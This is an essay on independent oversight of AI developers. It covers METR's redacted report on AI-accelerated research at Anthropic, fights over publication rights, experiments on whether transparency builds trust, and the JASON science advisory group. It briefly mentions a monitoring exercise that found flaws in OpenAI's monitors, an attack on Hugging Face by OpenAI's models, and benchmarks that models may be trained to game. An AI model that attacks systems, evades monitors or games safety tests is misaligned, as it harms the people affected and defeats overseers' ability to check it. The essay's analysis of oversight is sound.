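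METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR also found no bottleneck holding progress back.

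Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This damages some of the conclusions much more than others. Readers who ignore everything hidden can still get from the published benchmark analysis to a range of 1.1 to 2.9, which is not very different from METR's informal 1.3 to 3. They have far less to go on for the 80%. The same is true of the bottlenecks, which matter most to anyone asking whether the acceleration will continue, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

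### How the redaction statement works

METR and Anthropic divided control over the report roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic shows METR non-public material. METR alone chooses its methods and draws its conclusions.
2. Anthropic removes any non-public information it wants from the text, without needing METR's agreement.
3. METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so, and whether any finding depends significantly on the missing material.
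4. METR describes the important gaps in general terms, either in a table or where they occur in the text.

The third step gives the arrangement most of its value. Without it, METR could only announce that it had seen everything and was satisfied, and readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic had removed a product name or the whole argument. METR's statements have varied a good deal.

| Review | What METR told readers about the missing evidence |
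|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | It did not affect the conclusions |
| Four companies, May 2026 | None of it was important, except where noted |
| Anthropic's August risk report, November 2026 | The report describes every important redaction |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | It included most of the most informative evidence |

The last row of the table makes the milder statements above it easier to believe, because a reviewer who always reported that nothing important was missing would soon be in the same position as the captured reviewer who gave ten consecutive all-clears.

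METR's table in the November report lists the information METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement that comes from better methods rather than more computing), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can use the table to work out which conclusions are supported by information they can't see, and a reader who later gets access, such as a legislator, would know what to ask for.

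The table doesn't show which way the redacted evidence points, or how strongly. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it published only the part of its argument it was allowed to make, and that a stronger case exists. That may be so, but readers who assume the redactions hide decisive evidence are probably wrong. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden, so their descriptions are a little vague.

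Evidence that METR never collected is a separate problem from redaction. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed this, though the definition of a redaction didn't require it to. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether the check would have embarrassed Anthropic.

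### Just under a factor of two

The access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public in August with what it wrote privately. In the public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's account of METR's findings, Anthropic's private central estimate was slightly under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

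The public sentence is true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine 1.3, and would not know that the company considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

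This is the best evidence in the episode that confidential review is worth having. An outsider with only the public report could not have caught the difference. Anthropic also deserves some credit for giving METR the private version and letting it publish the comparison. But the correction came almost three months late, and METR estimated that Anthropic was by then progressing about twice as fast as it had before.

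### The fight over publication rights

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Within days OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

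The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second seems reasonable, and its main drawback is that it requires more staff. The first could do real harm, because an employee is unlikely to criticise the company to an evaluator while a colleague is in the room.

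Anthropic's terms in November were compatible with Amodei's promise as he worded it, since METR published its key findings and Anthropic did not edit them. But the promise covered findings, and most of the argument was about evidence. A third person told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The two overlap almost entirely in a report about how fast a company's research is going.

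Some experts objected to the arrangement itself because the companies choose who reviews them. They told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. On this view, a better contract between METR and Anthropic would not be enough, since Anthropic could invite a different evaluator next time.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told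 that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle this because the relevant messages are confidential. OpenAI may have had a real leak. Even so, OpenAI employees who read that three colleagues lost their jobs, at least one of them over contact with an evaluator, will probably hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions candidly. The three researchers wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. A written rule about what staff may tell an evaluator, agreed before the evaluator arrives, would protect both the company's secrets and its employees.

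### Whether the evidence should be public

In September, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. She works at METR but was speaking for herself. Six weeks later, METR published a report that fell well short of this standard.

Cotra argues that the science is still immature. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. By contrast, a laboratory that tests drinking water for lead compares a measurement with a legal limit, so anyone who trusts the laboratory not to lie can learn nearly everything from the verdict. AI companies publish alignment benchmarks (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends), but they may have trained their models to do well on them. Their safety claims are also too vague to confirm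 or refute. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing", and that evaluators should mostly be producing new evidence, as scientists do.

She expects three benefits from publishing it. Companies could learn about one another's safety practices in enough detail to copy them. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from rapid progress, could help set standards. And people could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Readers would still have to trust METR not to lie, but would no longer have to trust its scientific judgment.

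The November assessment supports her on that last point. The METR team was not unanimous, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If well-informed people disagree this much, the verdict depends partly on who made the assessment, and readers need to see the evidence so they can allow for that.

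The companies' strongest reply concerns her first benefit. Copying a way of catching a misbehaving AI agent is harmless, even welcome, but copying whatever made Anthropic's research faster is the harm that Anthropic says it wants to prevent. It described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". People who fear rapid AI progress can't easily dismiss this reply, because publishing a method for faster research would probably make the race worse.

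Anthropic's reason justifies some of the redactions better than others. Details of bottlenecks could show a rival where to focus its effort, but an overall estimate of algorithmic progress would mostly confirm that large gains are possible, which rivals can already guess from using Claude. Because Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons to remove the same passages, outsiders can't tell which decided a particular case.

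On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by December 11.

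Byrne has the stronger argument. Fear of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the material, but legislators don't compete with Anthropic. Anthropic could answer that committees leak, but it would then have to explain why it can trust an outside nonprofit with the material and not a few members of Parliament under similar conditions, perhaps reading it in a closed room without taking copies. Confidential disclosure would let people from a very different institution review METR's conclusions, though the public would still have to take the legislators' word.

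Companies also cite the danger of misuse as a reason for secrecy. Anthropic didn't give this reason in November, but it applies to the monitoring exercises, because a full account of how to get past a company's monitors would help anyone who wanted to do so. Once a company has repaired a flaw and somebody has checked the repair, most of the case for hiding the details is gone. On October 22 METR published the results of a three-week exercise it carried out at OpenAI with Redwood Research. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny points out that METR has not verified this.

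Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, it published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. She still thought she could tell a careful reader of that report that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". Nobody at METR could say that about the November assessment. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions too, but he accepts them if Anthropic would otherwise have refused the investigation. That is a fair judgment on one report, but as a general policy it would let each company decide how much redaction to require in exchange for access, and companies would probably require more over time.

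### Friends of the laboratory

The complaint that METR is too close to the companies is more convincing when it concerns staff than when it concerns money. One member of the November team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, which is about as much as a conflict-of-interest policy can do.

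METR rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, found gaps in its monitoring and said its August report understated the acceleration. These criticisms are evidence against the concern that friendship made METR lenient. In the worked example, a single adverse finding ruled out a reviewer who clears everything, although a cleverer captured reviewer might stage a few such findings.

The headline finding in November is weaker evidence of independence, because Anthropic had little reason to dislike it. Amodei had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and news that its products were improving twice as fast might please some investors. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. The criticism of the August report is stronger evidence, because Anthropic probably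 didn't want to be told that it had given the public too low a number.

Closeness between evaluators and developers could also bias an evaluation through shared assumptions, which are harder to detect than leniency. People who read the same forecasts and socialize together may overlook the same things, and disclosure forms don't cover this. Mowshowitz offers some evidence against this in METR's case, since by his account the team had not expected substantial acceleration and changed its mind. A second evaluator with the same access, drawn from outside the field, would be a stronger safeguard. A government statistician, for example, could judge the confidence intervals and might have no prior opinion about recursive self-improvement.

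The company could stop inviting either evaluator. METR acknowledged in its November report that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

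## Experiments on whether openness makes decisions seem legitimate

METR published its reasons for thinking that Anthropic's progress had sped up, but the interviews and much of the evidence stayed private. Since about 2010, political scientists have been testing whether people accept decisions explained in this way, mostly using hypothetical scenarios about school rules, hospital budgets and fines.

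Most of these experiments use vignettes. The researchers write a short account of a decision and vary a detail, such as whether the meeting was open. They give each participant one version at random, then ask how fair the decision was or how much the participant trusts whoever made it. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups' answers must come from the detail that varied.

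### Watching a decision or reading the reasons

In 2009, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguished transparency of rationale from transparency of process. *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) explains that transparency of rationale means publishing a decision with the facts and reasons behind it, while keeping the deliberations secret. Transparency of process means releasing information about anything leading up to the decision that might have affected it. Sweden's parliament mostly offers transparency of rationale. The parties settle the votes in committee or in private negotiations, then use the public debate to defend what they have agreed.

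Officials can open a process to the public before, during or after a decision. They could publish the American government's framework for testing AI models in advance, broadcast the meetings between testers and a developer live, or release the minutes afterwards. METR's explanation of why it settled on a factor of two is an example of openness about the reasons for a decision.

Theorists disagree about whether people should be persuaded by seeing what officials did or by hearing their reasons afterwards. On an economic view, a sensible citizen ignores the reasons, because officials can always invent good ones, and wants to see what they did. Deliberative democrats expect people to take the reasons as sincere and judge the argument, so a good argument can win over someone who dislikes the decision.

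De Fine Licht and Naurin point out that officials can also stage a process for its audience. After the European Union put television cameras in ministers' meetings, the commissioner Margot Wallström remarked that "we are gaining weight", because the private lunches before the meetings had become much longer. An AI tester who had to broadcast its meetings with a developer could similarly hold the real discussion by phone beforehand.

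### Reasons after a closed meeting

In an experiment published in 2014, Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam tested the distinction on upper secondary school students. Each participant read one of five versions of a story in which representatives of students and teachers met the school's principal to decide the rules on mobile phones in classrooms and on formal complaints against teachers. Participants then rated how fair the procedure had been.

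| Version | What the participant learned |
|---|---|
| Closed, no reasons | Only what the meeting decided |
| Closed, with reasons | The representatives explained the decisions afterwards |
| Open, no extract | Students could watch by web camera, and the representatives gave reasons |
| Open, good discussion | The same, with an extract in which the representatives weighed each other's arguments |
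| Open, bargaining | The same, with an extract in which they made demands and threats |

Participants rated the closed meeting without reasons as less fair than all the others. When the representatives explained their decision afterwards, participants rated the closed meeting about as fair as the open meeting with no extract and the open meeting with bargaining. Only the open meeting with an extract of a good discussion was rated significantly fairer than the closed meeting with reasons. *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, a working paper on the experiment, concludes that full openness improves on careful explanation only when people see respectful and rational argument.

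This is encouraging for a confidential overseer, who can give reasons but can't let the public watch its meetings. It also suggests that opening the meetings might not help an overseer much, because negotiating redactions with a developer would probably look more like the bargaining than the good discussion.

De Fine Licht and Naurin report which differences were statistically significant but not how large they were, so a modest advantage for the open meetings could have gone undetected. All three open versions also included the reasons. The experiment therefore measured what watching adds to an explanation and can't show the effect of watching without one.

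### When lives are at stake

Openness did worse when de Fine Licht studied health care instead of mobile phones. In an experiment she published in 2011, ordinary citizens read a newspaper article about health authorities that stopped funding in vitro fertilisation to spend more on psychiatric care for adolescents. The versions varied in whether doctors or politicians decided, whether a citizens' panel advised them, and whether the article presented the decision favourably. A control group learned what the decision was, but not who made it or how.

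The control group ended up trusting the health care institutions most. The difference was statistically significant even in comparison with the group that read a favourable article about a decision citizens had helped to make.

De Fine Licht and Naurin explain this with Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock's idea of a taboo trade-off. People feel that some things, such as a human life and money, should not be traded for each other. They may know that every health budget involves such trades, but they dislike seeing one spelled out. A simpler explanation is that the control group, which didn't know who had made the decision, had nobody in particular to blame.

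In another 2014 experiment, with 1,032 participants, De Fine Licht directly tested the role of subject matter. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) describes two cases, a town that closed a library to fund a non-profit and one that built pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers. Participants read either that the public had learned nothing about how officials decided, had been given reasons afterwards, or had been able to follow the process and take part. They then rated how fair the decision was and said whether they would accept it or protest.

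With full openness, people accepted the library's closure even when they disagreed with it. In the traffic case, full openness made them more willing to protest than reasons given afterwards did. According to the IBM Center, de Fine Licht still thought either kind of openness was better than none, a milder conclusion than the health care experiment suggests. Her doctoral thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?* (de Fine Licht, 2014), drew on five experiments. It concluded that openness can do harm, most notably in decisions about life and death, and that justifications alone can work as well as more demanding kinds of openness, or better.

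A decision to release a frontier model may well be a taboo trade-off. A reviewer might accept a small chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, because the model is also useful to millions of people. The reviewer could lose support by publishing that reasoning. That isn't a good reason to hide it, since the people who object may be right. De Fine Licht and Naurin note that a fall in perceived legitimacy can be valuable when openness exposes corruption or other misbehaviour.

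Routine meetings can disappoint people too. In a 2010 experiment by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, people who were shown the minutes of a local council thought the council was less competent than people who weren't shown them did. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite his work when they discuss people who expect policy-making to be an orderly search for the best option and are unpleasantly surprised. AI evaluators risk the same reaction. Someone who expects a model's danger to be expressed as a single number may take a range as wide as METR's as a sign that the evaluators don't know what they are doing.

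### Three Dutch regulators

The experiment closest to AI regulation concerns agencies that inspect other organisations. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,546 Dutch adults, each about one assigned regulator (financial markets, education or health care).

A control group read only a short description of the agency. Everyone else also read that the agency had caught an organisation breaking the rules and given it a second chance, and that it later imposed a sanction. The researchers then split these readers into four groups:

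- The first read only that the agency had imposed the sanction.
- The second also read how the agency reached the decision, for instance through hearings.
- The third read why, which was mainly to protect vulnerable customers, clients or pupils.
- The fourth read both explanations.

All participants then answered nine questions about the agency's competence, honesty and concern for the public, and the researchers combined the answers into one measure of trust.

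People who read a few paragraphs about the decision trusted the agency more than the control group did, a modest but useful effect for so little text. The version they read accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust. If the five groups were about equal in size, the published test statistics imply a gap of roughly 0.35 standard deviations between the control group and the rest. At that gap, a typical person who read about the decision would trust the agency more than about 64% of the control group did.

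Reasons added almost nothing across the three agencies combined. Readers who got only the reasons differed from the other informed readers by about 0.04 standard deviations, and the data suggest that a difference of more than about 0.17 in either direction is unlikely. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons, because some of the other readers had also seen them, along with the procedure.

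Giving reasons did help the education inspectorate, by about 0.28 standard deviations. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that people examine an explanation closely only when they doubt the decision. Most participants were happy to see a lender punished, but a heavy fine on a school takes money from its pupils. If this is right, an AI overseer's reasons will matter most when it makes an unpopular decision, such as withdrawing a model that people use every day.

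The financial regulator is probably the best stand-in for an AI regulator, since it supervises private companies in a technical field that few people follow. Only 27.8% of participants had a reasonable idea of what it does, compared with more than half for each of the other two agencies. It was also the only agency for which reading about the decision had no significant effect on trust. But each version of the financial story had only about 100 readers, so the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. The estimates were all positive and are consistent with a smaller real effect.

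A more serious problem is that the control group never learned that the agency had punished anybody, so the other participants may have trusted the agency more because it was tough rather than because it was open. Two results fit this interpretation. Participants generally agreed more with the sanction than with the second chance, except in the education case, and people who read only the decision gained about as much trust as people who read an explanation.

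AI overseers usually announce that a model has passed, but the Dutch experiment tested something close to an adverse finding. A regulator therefore can't rely on the experiment to show that explaining its approvals would earn the same trust.

The three regulators paid for the data collection, and three of the six researchers worked for them. The regulators had an interest in showing that publicity about their decisions builds trust, but the researchers published the weak result for one of them, the financial regulator.

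### Secrecy can be impressive

So far openness has mostly helped or made little difference, with health care as the main exception. But secrecy can make a claim more convincing. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy. In one, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

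In another experiment, participants read two real government papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council. The papers took opposite sides on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified. *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes their report that most people thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned, whichever one it was. In The New York Times, the researchers described this as a rule of thumb that leads people to overvalue information simply because it is secret.

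An AI overseer could gain unearned credibility from this. "Our classified tests found no serious risk" may sound more authoritative than the same claim about public tests, although the reader has less reason to believe it. The participants could read the papers they were judging, but the public can't read classified test results.

Anonymity can have a similar effect. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two experiments on nationally representative samples in which messages from unnamed officials won more support for covert action than attributable messages did. The effect came from what people inferred about the operation's chances of success, not from party loyalty. The unnamed sources who described the American AI testing framework mostly complained about it, but an administration could also use unnamed sources to reassure people.

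People can even misjudge how open a decision was. De Fine Licht's *Transparency actually* (2014) reports an experiment with 1,099 participants. Those who thought a decision had been open also thought it fairer and were more willing to accept it. But they based their impression of openness largely on cues, such as statements by outsiders, and actual openness had no direct effect on whether they accepted the decision. An overseer might therefore gain more acceptance if a respected professor called its process transparent than if it actually made the process transparent. The same would apply to METR's table of redactions, which most people will hear about, if at all, through someone else's description.

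### How much a good result excuses

People seem to care more about results than about secrecy, at least in foreign policy. Rachel Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* (2020) reports three experiments from November 2018, each with 1,000 American adults. Each participant read about American interventions in two crises, one involving a repressive dictator and the other a civil war that threatened to spread. The government told the public about one operation and kept the other "completely secret from the American public".

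Participants rated their approval of the operation on a seven-point scale before they knew the outcome. Myrick then told each of them, at random, that the operation had succeeded or failed, and they rated their approval again. Secrecy reduced approval only slightly, and learning the outcome affected it far more.

She then looked for circumstances in which people would reject secrecy whatever the result. In some versions, the government sent soldiers instead of money and weapons. In others, more than 80% of the public opposed the intervention, or military experts agreed that secrecy would make no difference to the outcome. In all of these cases, people were still willing to accept secrecy in exchange for success, though they preferred openness most clearly when secrecy had no practical advantage.

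Polls from a real war show how strongly success can affect public support. Myrick cites earlier research that found average support for intervention in Panama was 32% before the American invasion of December 1989 and 82.5% shortly after the country's military leader, Manuel Noriega, surrendered.

Public tolerance of secrecy also depends on the reason for it. Myrick's later experiment, in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (2023), found a general aversion to secret negotiations. People were more tolerant when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less tolerant when a government wanted to avoid criticism at home. Critics of the American AI framework proposed a similar division, with secret tests and public rules. The findings also suggest that people would be more tolerant of the administration withholding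 the framework if it gave a security reason, whether or not the reason was good, than if it gave almost no reason.

An AI overseer can't rely on its successes to justify its secrecy, because the public mostly can't see them. But the public would easily see an AI disaster, and people who judge mainly by results would probably blame the overseer even if it had worked carefully. Procedure and reasons are therefore likely to matter more for an AI overseer than they did for the governments in Myrick's stories.

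### Whom Americans would trust with advanced AI

Americans want someone to oversee advanced AI but don't agree on who. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025, before the government's current testing programme existed. They asked how important it is that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered six or higher and 48% answered ten.

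They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of the answers that named an institution went to multinational or public-private partnerships, ahead of private firms and the American government.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but people could just as well have chosen it because they firmly believed nobody on the list deserved their trust. An overseer would need to know which, because a good explanation might persuade someone with no opinion, while someone who distrusts every institution may dismiss it as empty words.

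People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose international bodies. With each extra point on the importance scale, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%, the odds of choosing the American government rose by about 12%, and the odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9%. Yet 72% of the same sample rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least six out of ten, and people who worried more about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the American government or private firms.

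This preference for partnerships fits Pozen's point that it matters what kinds of people share a secret, but the survey didn't ask people why they held it.

The wording also makes the survey weak evidence about who should oversee AI, though the answers are good evidence that Americans want oversight. Managing and operating an AI system is a different job from inspecting one, and a person could sensibly trust a company to run a model and a government to check it. The list also had no independent evaluator like METR and no panel of experts.

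### Good explanations from a bad overseer

Participants in these experiments had nothing at stake. A person who reads about an invented regulator for two minutes has no child in the school and no savings with the lender, and can answer generously without risking either. The school experiment came closest to real stakes, since its participants were students and the rules concerned their own phones and complaints, but the meeting never took place.

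Participants also mostly saw each explanation once, with nobody to contradict it. A real overseer publishes similar statements for years, and its critics reply within hours. With repetition, reasons that first sounded thoughtful may start to seem formulaic, or people may come to trust an overseer whose reasons have held up. An experiment with a single exposure can't distinguish between these possibilities.

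Most importantly, the experiments measured perceived legitimacy, which an overseer can have without being trustworthy. The researchers wrote plausible reasons themselves, and a captured reviewer could hire someone to do the same. If reasons raise trust equally in an honest reviewer and a captured one, they leave the public no better at telling the two apart. A useful experiment would have to include an overseer who doesn't deserve trust and test whether people notice.

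### An experiment on an AI overseer's statement

None of the experiments described here gave people an AI overseer's all-clear and varied what came with it. A simple version would tell everyone that a government office had tested a new frontier model in private and approved its release. Each participant would then read one of four statements:

1. The verdict alone, saying that the office found no unacceptable risk.
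2. The verdict with reasons, including the kinds of test, the main results and what the office left out for security.
3. The same reasons with a dissent, in which a named member of the review team explains why she would have delayed the release.
4. The same reasons with a release date, on which the office promises to publish the withheld evidence.

The researchers should ask participants separately whether the office had the right to decide, whether they accept the decision, and whether the office seems honest and competent. Learning that an insider opposed the release may make people less willing to accept it but more willing to believe that the office isn't hiding disagreement. A single trust score would average these two effects and might show no effect at all.

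The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. The Dutch experiment found a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations between people who read about a decision and people who didn't. Differences between four versions of one statement will probably be smaller, so 0.2 is a reasonable target. Call this difference *d*. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the number needed in each group is:

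n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 393

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both group averages. Four groups of 393 make 1,572 people, about the size of the whole Dutch sample. Because *d* is squared, detecting a difference of 0.1 would take four times as many people.

Testing several differences at once raises the chance of a false alarm. If the researchers plan to compare reasons with the bare verdict, the dissent with reasons alone, and the release date with reasons alone, they can correct for this by dividing the 5% significance threshold by three. They would then need about 524 people per group, or 2,096 in all.

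To test whether people can recognise a bad overseer, the researchers would write a second set of statements for an office that did poor work. Its reasons might sound just as fluent, but a careful reader could tell from them that the office had tested an older model or skipped the most dangerous capability. The researchers would mainly look at whether reasons raise trust more for the good office than for the bad one. That comparison involves four averages instead of two, which doubles the number of people needed to about 785 per group. With four statements from each office, the experiment would need 6,280 people, and more if the researchers corrected for several comparisons.

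A month later, the researchers could also tell the same people that the model had caused harm, and ask them about the office again. Those who had read the dissent might think better of the office for publishing it, or much worse of the office for ignoring it.

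## JASON: scientists with security clearances as reviewers

JASON, a group of American scientists, has reviewed secret evidence since 1960. Unlike the invented overseers in the experiments on openness, it has a real record, and some of its reports have become public, so people can compare them with later events. Most members are university professors, and eleven members over the years have been Nobel laureates. They hold security clearances but keep their academic jobs. They study technical questions from officials, usually about military matters, and write reports that the officials are free to ignore.

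After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, JASON's founders wanted younger scientists to help with defence, as physicists had during the Second World War. The group is named after the leader of the Argonauts, and the name isn't an acronym. Mildred Goldberger, who was married to one of the founders, suggested it because she disliked the Pentagon's name, "Project Sunrise".

### How a study works

JASON's existing members choose new ones. The group now has about 70 members, according to *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, HigherGov's listing of a Pentagon contract notice from May 2026. *JASON in Europe* (Ienna and Turchetti, 2023) describes how, in the group's early years, the Pentagon proposed a list of problems and the members picked from it. Congress sometimes orders a study, and the members have at least once studied a question that no official had asked them.

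The physicist Richard Garwin (1995), a JASON member, described how the group worked in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing*. Members did most of the work in a summer session of six or seven weeks and held two short meetings in Washington, in spring and autumn. The agency sponsoring a study supplied background documents and briefings, many of them classified. Members wrote about ten substantial reports each summer, and about half of all JASON reports were unclassified. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit contractor, has handled travel, secure rooms and paperwork.

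JASON's members control who joins and what they conclude, but they give their report to the sponsor, who decides what happens to it. JASON can write an unclassified version, which the sponsor must clear before the public can read it. METR, by contrast, publishes its own reports on AI companies, though with gaps.

### Vietnam

Most people first heard of JASON in 1971, when The New York Times published the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of the Vietnam War. Until then, the group and its role in the war had been almost entirely secret.

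In the summer of 1966, JASON scientists concluded that American bombing had caused very high casualties but had done little to reduce traffic on the Ho Chi Minh trail, which supplied the communist forces in the South. They proposed instead a barrier made partly of minefields and barbed wire and partly of a network of acoustic, seismic, infrared and magnetic sensors. The sensors sent their signals to a base in Thailand, where computers worked out the enemy's position so that aircraft could bomb it. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara approved the barrier that September and announced it a year later without mentioning the scientists.

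JASON's other Vietnam study began after the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official suggest using a nuclear weapon now and then to keep the enemy guessing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. Dyson and three other members were appalled and decided to analyse the idea. Dyson, Gomer and colleagues' *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, dated March 1967, argued against it on purely military grounds. Kucia's *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam* quotes the study's conclusion that using such weapons offered "no military advantage commensurate with its political cost".

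JASON's exposure in 1971 led to protests. In April 1972, professors and students occupied the physics building at Columbia University, as Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation* recounts. In June, a group of scientists threw the physicist and JASON member Murray Gell-Mann out of the Collège de France in Paris, where he had come to talk about quarks (Science for the People's *European Confrontation Spoils Jason’s Summer Vacation* reprints the leaflet). Somebody burned down another member's garage. When critics asked members what they had been doing for the Pentagon, the members replied that they were "not free to answer", a phrase Science for the People quoted back at them.

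The secrecy hurt even those members who had argued for restraint. The physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote the nuclear study with three others, recalls in *What is JASON?* that people learned its title and its authors' names soon after it began to circulate. Some who knew only those details assumed the group had played a more sinister role in the war than it had. Weinberg couldn't correct them because the text was still classified. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and waited 19 years.

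Weinberg thinks the study's analysis was honest, but he says the conclusions "were pretty much what we expected from the beginning", and he would not have helped write it if he had expected a different answer. The authors also left out their ethical objections so that readers would not doubt their impartiality. An official reading the report in 1967 would have seen a neutral military assessment and had no way of knowing that the idea had appalled its authors before they started. A reviewer can be independent of the sponsor without being neutral, and a short statement of why the authors took up the question would have told readers more than the show of impartiality did.

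Outsiders could not judge whether the advice worked, either. Ienna and Turchetti describe JASON physicists telling protesters that they had helped prevent nuclear war in Asia. The protesters thought this influence was illusory and that the Pentagon had drawn the scientists into supporting weapons that killed civilians. Weinberg never learned whether the report had any effect, or whether anyone had seriously planned to use the weapons. Seymour Deitchman, a security consultant at the time, said that to his knowledge the talk of using them stopped after the report. His recollection is some evidence that the report had an effect, but it is only one person's account.

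### The 1995 study of nuclear testing

By 1995 JASON was working much more openly. President Clinton wanted a treaty banning nuclear tests, and American officials disagreed about whether it should allow small ones. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, asked JASON how much tests of various sizes would add to confidence in the existing arsenal. The chair, physicist Sidney Drell, brought in as full authors four people with long careers at the laboratories.

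The four-page summary, *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), named all 14 authors, set out three assumptions and gave seven conclusions with reasons. It said the United States could have high confidence in its weapons, based on more than 1,000 past tests. It also said that tests of up to 500 tons would help in the long run only if they continued indefinitely, which would turn the ban into a limit on the size of tests. The authors found no persuasive case for "hydronuclear" tests, which release less nuclear energy than four pounds of TNT. They supported experiments in which the material never reaches criticality, the point at which it can sustain a chain reaction.

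The figures for each weapon remained secret, including its performance margin, which is the gap between the lowest yield designers expect from the first stage and the lowest yield that will work. In places, the public version referred readers to a fuller discussion in the classified text. Outsiders could follow the argument but not check the numbers.

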